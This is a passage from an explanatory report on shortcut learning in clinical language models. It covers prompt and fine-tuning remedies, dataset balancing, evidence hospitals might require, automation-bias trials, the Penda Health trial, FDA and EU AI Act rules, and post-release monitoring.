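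None of these datasets is clinical, and doubtful labels could be a particular problem in medicine. A small model will often get mislabelled items wrong, so interpolated learning could treat them as minority items and spread their features. When Korakakis and colleagues tested the method with 5% of the training labels wrong, it scored 64.8% on ordinary MultiNLI items, compared with 41.8% for ordinary training. But so few wrong labels would not normally halve a model's accuracy, so something else may have gone wrong in that experiment.

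### When a hospital can only write prompts

All of these methods change a model's weights, so a hospital that only sends prompts to a company's model cannot use them. It could instead fine-tune an open model, or a hosted one if the provider allows it. Otherwise, it has to rely on better prompts and separate checks.

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* compares several of these options on social history notes from intensive care. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 models wrongly reported current or past drug use in notes that documented none.

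| Model and method | Patient drinks or used to drink | No documented drinking | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| 70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.6 |
| 70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 34.7 |
| 70B, warning against assumptions | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35.3 |
| 70B, reasoning before answering | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27.0 |
| 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 35.7 |
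| 8B, after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20.2 |

Every method reduced false reports, but the examples and the warning reduced them about equally for both kinds of notes. They seem to have made the model more cautious in general without weakening its association between alcohol and drugs. Only reasoning and fine-tuning substantially narrowed the gap between the two kinds of notes. Deleting the mentions of alcohol lowered the larger model's error rate from 66.2% to 55.2%, so those words explain only part of the gap. Mentions of smoking, which had a similar effect, may explain some of the rest.

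These error rates do not measure whether the remedies make models miss real drug use. A model that always answered "none" would never report drug use wrongly, but it would miss every patient who used drugs.

The warning instructed the model to extract only what the note explicitly stated. A stricter prompt could require a quotation for each answer, and ordinary software could then check that the quotation appears in the record. This would catch invented quotations, but not genuine ones that fail to support the answer. It also works poorly for "neutral" answers, because no single sentence proves that a record leaves something out.

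A direct instruction can reduce a known bias. Ahsan and Wallace told their models not to make assumptions based on race, which reduced the difference in outputs between otherwise identical Black and White patients in four of five tests. In the fifth, about cocaine abuse, the instruction led to overcorrection.

Having a model reason before it answers lowered most models' scores in Wu and colleagues' broad study of clinical text, so it is not a dependable remedy. A separate model can check the answers, but it may make the same errors. Another check is to ask the same question with the patient's record removed or replaced by another patient's. If the answer stays the same when the new record should change it, a person should review the case.

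### Building better datasets

Clinicians could also write test items that contain fewer cues. Herlihy and Rudinger propose rewarding clinicians for informative inferences, because a clinician who is short of time has an incentive to write something true but trivial. In information theory, learning that a statement is true provides log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, where *p* is how likely it already seemed. "The patient has a chronic condition" provides 0.07 bits if it is true of 95% of patients, while a statement true of 5% provides 4.3 bits.

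Herlihy and Rudinger did not test this kind of reward, and it could create a new cue. If writers earned more for surprising entailments, rare diseases might become a sign of entailment. Herlihy and Rudinger doubt that creative prompts can avoid the usual patterns without introducing new, "corrective" artifacts.

They also propose giving clinicians a fixed pool of useful statements and asking which ones hold for each premise. The same statement could then have different labels for different patients, so a model would be less able to guess the label from the statement's wording.

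The wording of naturally occurring statements is also less likely to give away the answer. The people who write a trial's eligibility criteria, for example, don't have a particular patient or label in mind. Their wording can still hint at the label, because patients seldom meet some criteria. Items written after a model's training cutoff can't have been memorized, but they can contain the same cues as older items, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new pairs in the style of MultiNLI did.

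Finding and reducing shortcuts takes expert time. Four clinicians wrote MedNLI over six weeks. If they each worked 40 hours a week, it took 960 hours, or about four minutes per pair, though they may have worked less. Checking existing pairs takes less time. At a minute per opinion, getting two more opinions on each of MedNLI's 1,422 test pairs would take about 47 hours.

### Can removing cues do harm?

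Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing a dataset either leaves some cues behind or removes what a model needs to learn. In their example of four training items, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorize the word pairs, and it will then misread "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would remove that shortcut but leave the model nothing to learn.

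Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are useful knowledge. A reader often has to fill in what a text leaves out, and assuming the most common case is a sensible guess. They would prefer datasets with more context and models that decline to answer, or ask the user, when there isn't enough context.

Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives a simple mathematical example in which removing one misleading feature raises the weight on another from 2/3 to 1. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that a language model's internal representations encoded more of a bias the harder they pushed the model away from it. The model may not use that information, but later training could cause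 it to.

*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* tested gradient reversal on structured medical data. The method raised the share of diabetes cases found among patients over 50 by 22 percentage points, but the gap between age groups more than doubled because the model found fewer cases among patients under 30. The older group had only nine cases, so the gain was two patients. Across five random seeds, the average change in the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

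Some of the harm from balancing comes from discarding data. *When More is Less* (2023) examined 61 cases in which adding a second hospital's data had improved a model. Balancing disease rates between the hospitals then made the model worse in 26 of them, probably because it left less data. Balancing helped more consistently when the amount of data was held constant. In Brown and colleagues' effusion models, matching ages made predictions fairer without reducing performance.

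The objection is strongest against balancing everything, which NLI does not require. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that partial balancing removes some misleading correlations and can help models generalize. A dataset could pair each hypothesis with three premises, one for each label. The hypothesis alone would then not indicate the label, but the two texts together still would. For the hypothesis "kidney function is normal", clinicians would need to find one patient with normal tests, one with abnormal tests and one whose notes don't mention the kidneys. MedNLI does the reverse, pairing each premise with three hypotheses.

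## What should be shown before a language model is used on patient text?

Before using a language model on patient text, a hospital should have evidence that the model's answers depend on the record and that the model improves care. Neither US guidance nor the EU's AI Act specifies a test for shortcuts, so hospitals will usually have to ask for the first kind of evidence themselves. Evidence of improved care exists for only a few uses. Some trials have found clear gains in speed or enrolment, but a large trial in Kenyan primary care found no clear effect on patients' health.

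### Seven things to ask for

| Requirement | Evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Which text the model reads, which question it answers, who sees the answer and what they do with it | Developer and hospital |
| Local notes | Results on a random sample of the hospital's recent notes, labelled by clinicians who have not seen the model's answers | Hospital |
| Baseline without the record | The same model's results with the record removed | Developer and hospital |
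| Altered cases | How often the answer changes when an edit to the record changes the correct answer, and how often it stays the same when only the wording changes | Developer |
| Subgroups | Missed cases and false alarms for each group of patients, with the number of patients | Hospital |
| Ambiguous cases | An answer for "not enough information" and a named person who follows it up | Hospital |
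| Monitoring | Regular review of randomly chosen outputs, and a repeat of the tests after every model update | Hospital and developer |

The stated use determines which errors matter. Many more false alarms are acceptable in software that marks doubtful sentences for a doctor to reread than in software that deletes those sentences itself.

A developer can test altered cases once and share the results with every customer, but only the hospital has the notes needed for a local test. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of errors at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. GPT-4o read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

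*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a workflow that sorts patients into eligible, not eligible and ambiguous. When a case is ambiguous, it emails the trial's investigator for the missing facts and reclassifies the patient after the reply. Its developers tested it only on synthetic cases. The model also has to recognize that a case is ambiguous, and Normand and colleagues found that overconfidence under uncertainty was one of the five main failure patterns in medication reviews.

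### Why balanced accuracy does not transfer

Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of each label, but real contradictions are rare. Suppose that 2% of the sentences in a hospital's AI-written summaries contradict the record. A checker catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the other sentences (its specificity). The share of its alarms that are right is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

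The table compares 10,000 sentences from a balanced benchmark with 10,000 from the hospital.

| | Balanced benchmark | Hospital summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that contradict the record | 5,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 180 |
| False alarms | 500 | 980 |
| Missed contradictions | 500 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 16% |

The checker's accuracy is 90% in both columns, yet in the hospital a program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate. The checker could still be useful, because a clinician who reread only the 1,160 flagged sentences out of 10,000 would find 180 of the 200 contradictions. But more than five in six alarms would be false, and the clinician might stop taking them seriously.

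This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the benchmark, but they can change if the checker relies on a shortcut. Discharge summaries contain many true statements that a finding is normal. If the checker treated "normal" as a sign of contradiction and its specificity fell to 80%, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

The same problem affects tests on real records if the sample contains unusually many positive cases. Normand and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.1% for detecting patients with a medication problem. Their figures imply that about 206 of the 277 patients had one, so about 94% of the alarms were correct. If only 10% of patients had a problem, about 40% of the same software's alarms would be correct.

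Local testing also requires a large random sample when errors are rare. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points, a hospital needs roughly 140 true contradictions. If 2% of sentences contain one, the sample would have to include about 7,000 sentences. The hospital can use a smaller test set if it adds known contradictions, measures sensitivity and specificity separately, and then uses its real error rate to calculate the share of alarms that would be correct.

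### Can clinicians catch the errors?

Developers often present model output as a draft that a clinician will check, and checking removes many errors but not all. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described procedures that nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the passage, but the least experienced of them left it in.

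Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarizes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to adequately correct each one. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

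Training physicians to evaluate AI output doesn't remove the risk that they will follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Physicians whose recommendations had no planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those whose recommendations had planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

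If a model shows its sources, a doctor can check whether they support its answer. This check is a form of natural language inference, with the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this check with 46 physicians and CORA, a tool that answers dermatology questions with citations. The physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

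The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, and in 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source did.

These last groups are small, and how convincing the sources looked was not randomized. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have rated its sources more generously. Some of the overall improvement could also come from looking at the question again. Still, the result is a reason not to treat visible citations as a sufficient safeguard.

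Clinicians also often don't fully follow good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Penda's clinics in which experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts. The experts rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

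The earlier safety review at Penda found harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%). The final notes fully or partly reflected that advice in 67 of the 115 (58%), whereas clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to adopt harmful advice. But the 58% probably overstates how often clinicians deferred to the model, because most of the cases first rated as major concerns involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's note. Such a mistake would remain in the final record even if the clinician had never read the advice.

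Showing physicians information about a model's reliability may help them when they consult it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other models' ratings. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The other models may have detected the planted errors more easily than they would natural ones, because different models often make the same natural mistakes.

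### What trials in care have found

The most direct evidence on patients' health comes from the Penda trial. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant read each note as the officer wrote it and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

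Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference could be due to chance. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

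Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the assistant, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Experts who reviewed notes from 2,000 consultations were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) appropriate in the AI group. Some of this difference may reflect better writing, because officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into their notes. Antibiotic costs were about 15 US cents lower per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost 4 cents.

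An earlier study of an almost identical tool at Penda had more favourable results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a collaboration with OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The later trial did not find a clear benefit to patients within two weeks, though fewer errors should eventually help them.

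Trials with more immediate outcomes have found clearer gains. In the randomized trial of RECTIFIER, the Mass General Brigham tool that screens patients for a heart failure study, 35 patients enrolled after AI-assisted screening and 19 after manual screening, according to MedPath's *AI-Powered Screening Doubles Enrollment Rate in Heart Failure Clinical Trial*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment* gives the group sizes as 2,242 and 2,234. The enrollment rate was therefore 1.6% with AI-assisted screening and 0.9% with manual screening, a gain of 0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 1.3).

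Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. *Accountability for large language models in health care* summarizes the trial, reporting that among 2,069 randomized patients, the average consultation fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes and patients found communication easier. The shorter consultations are a benefit only if specialists still learn what they need to know about the patient.

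In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents made over 20% fewer edits to AI-written summaries than to physicians' summaries to bring them to the same standard. Attending physicians rated the edited versions equal overall but found slightly more false statements in those that began as AI drafts.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes meta-analyses in which clinicians using language models diagnosed better on average than clinicians working alone, but the studies vary widely and have a substantial risk of bias. In two of the randomized trials it describes, doctors with AI did better than doctors without it but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

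### Comparing the model with usual care

A model that sometimes uses shortcuts can still improve care, because the people it assists also make mistakes. The decision to deploy it should be based on a comparison of care with and without the model.

Among the 55 patients screened by both software and a person in Syed and colleagues' Texas test, the software found five more eligible patients than the human screener but made three unsuitable recommendations, compared with the screener's one. This tradeoff is good if a coordinator reliably checks each recommendation, but dangerous if patients enter the trial unchecked.

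Tests for shortcuts are still necessary, because an average can hide harm to some patients. Suppose a model lowers the rate of missed diagnoses from 10% to 8% overall but raises it to 15% for the tenth of patients whose notes come from an outside clinic. Everyone else's rate falls to about 7.2%, and the model would look successful in a trial that reported only the average. A hospital that received more of its notes from outside clinics could get a worse result than the trial did. Testing altered cases and checking results by subgroup can reveal such a weakness before hospitals use the model on those patients.

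### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the first legal question is whether the software counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images, such as X-rays, or certain signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It must also work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth requirement, that the professional can "independently review the basis for the recommendations" and so need not rely primarily on them.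 Software that analyses notes for doctors may meet all four criteria.

The new guidance replaces a stricter version from 2022. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), it allows more products onto the market without FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence and that the FDA did not seek public comment before issuing it.

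The FDA guidance does not require tests for shortcuts. It is not legally binding, and it is about which software counts as a medical device. Its fourth criterion relies on the clinician's review, which is a weak protection against shortcuts. A shortcut gives the right answer in most cases, so a doctor who checks one recommendation at a time is unlikely to notice it. Chanda and colleagues' results also suggest that doctors can see the basis for a recommendation and still accept it when it is wrong.

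The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. They must manage risks, examine their data for bias, use test data suited to the intended setting, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias, and monitor it after release. Hospitals that use these systems must also oversee and monitor them.

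None of these duties has taken effect yet. According to the European Parliament, the new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The first group includes emergency triage software, and the second includes most AI medical devices. Parliament and the Council adopted the final text in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

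Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that both the AI requirements and device law will apply to AI-enabled medical devices, because lawmakers rejected device companies' request to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk category.

The Act does not mention any specific test for shortcuts, such as running the model without the patient record. However, its duties on bias, test data and robustness give regulators a reason to ask for one. For each stated use, a regulator could require developers to publish results with the record removed and with the record altered. Testing with the record removed needs no new labels, so it would add little to the cost of an evaluation.

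### Proposals for better evaluation

Developers are also building agents, systems that carry out a series of steps such as searching a record, ordering tests and proposing treatment. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, *PLOS Medicine*, 2026) argues that benchmarks for agents should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources, as well as the final output. An agent that orders every available test might reach the right diagnosis but expose the patient to needless procedures.

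Process measures could also expose some shortcuts that lead to correct answers. If an agent reports that a patient has no history of bleeding but its log shows that it never opened the older notes, the answer is unsupported even if it is true. Ahsan and Wallace found that models can leave out what influenced an answer, so logs of actions are better evidence here than the agent's written explanation.

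UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a benchmark from a team that included the University of Virginia's Aidong Zhang. Its 1,000 questions cover fairness, privacy, resilience, robustness and truthfulness. All 16 models tested did worse on these questions than on conventional medical knowledge questions. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and scored higher on average than the four models compared with them. Instructing models to behave safely improved their performance only slightly and inconsistently.

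The lowest scores were for racial equity, where the models averaged 0.11 and none exceeded 0.5. The researchers changed only a patient's sex, race or ethnicity and asked models to predict the risk of death or the cost of care. A model passed if its prediction stayed the same.

This test shows that the models are sensitive to demographic details, but it doesn't show which prediction is wrong. Sex can be legitimate evidence about the risk of death, so an accurate model might fail a test that requires identical answers for men and women. A hospital using such a test should subtract the changes that appear when the same question is repeated, as Gourabathina and colleagues did.

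### Monitoring after release

A small audit can be falsely reassuring. OpenAI reports that Penda reviewed 100 outputs from its early assistant and found none harmful, but the physician panel in the safety review later found harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be about 3 in 10,000, so the two reviews must have differed in more than luck, perhaps in the cases or the definition of harm. Even the panel's members applied different standards, and one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

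When a review of *n* random outputs finds no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful outputs could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper 95% confidence limit). For 100 outputs, that is 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, a hospital would have to review about 600 outputs and find no harmful ones.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* offers a practical format for checking AI-drafted notes. During a two-month pilot with 7,545 such notes, physicians checked 356 for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias, and rated how much harm each error could cause if uncorrected. A hospital using this format should choose the notes at random, because busy physicians may skip the difficult ones.

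The model can also change the records it later reads. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* reports that adding synthetic AI-written content to MIMIC-III records altered later AI summaries. Tentative diagnoses without support in the original record passed into the summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. A checker that compares a summary with the notes would also miss them, because the notes it uses as the premise now contain the unsupported diagnoses. Reviewers should therefore trace some statements back to evidence that no language model wrote, such as a laboratory result or the patient's own account.
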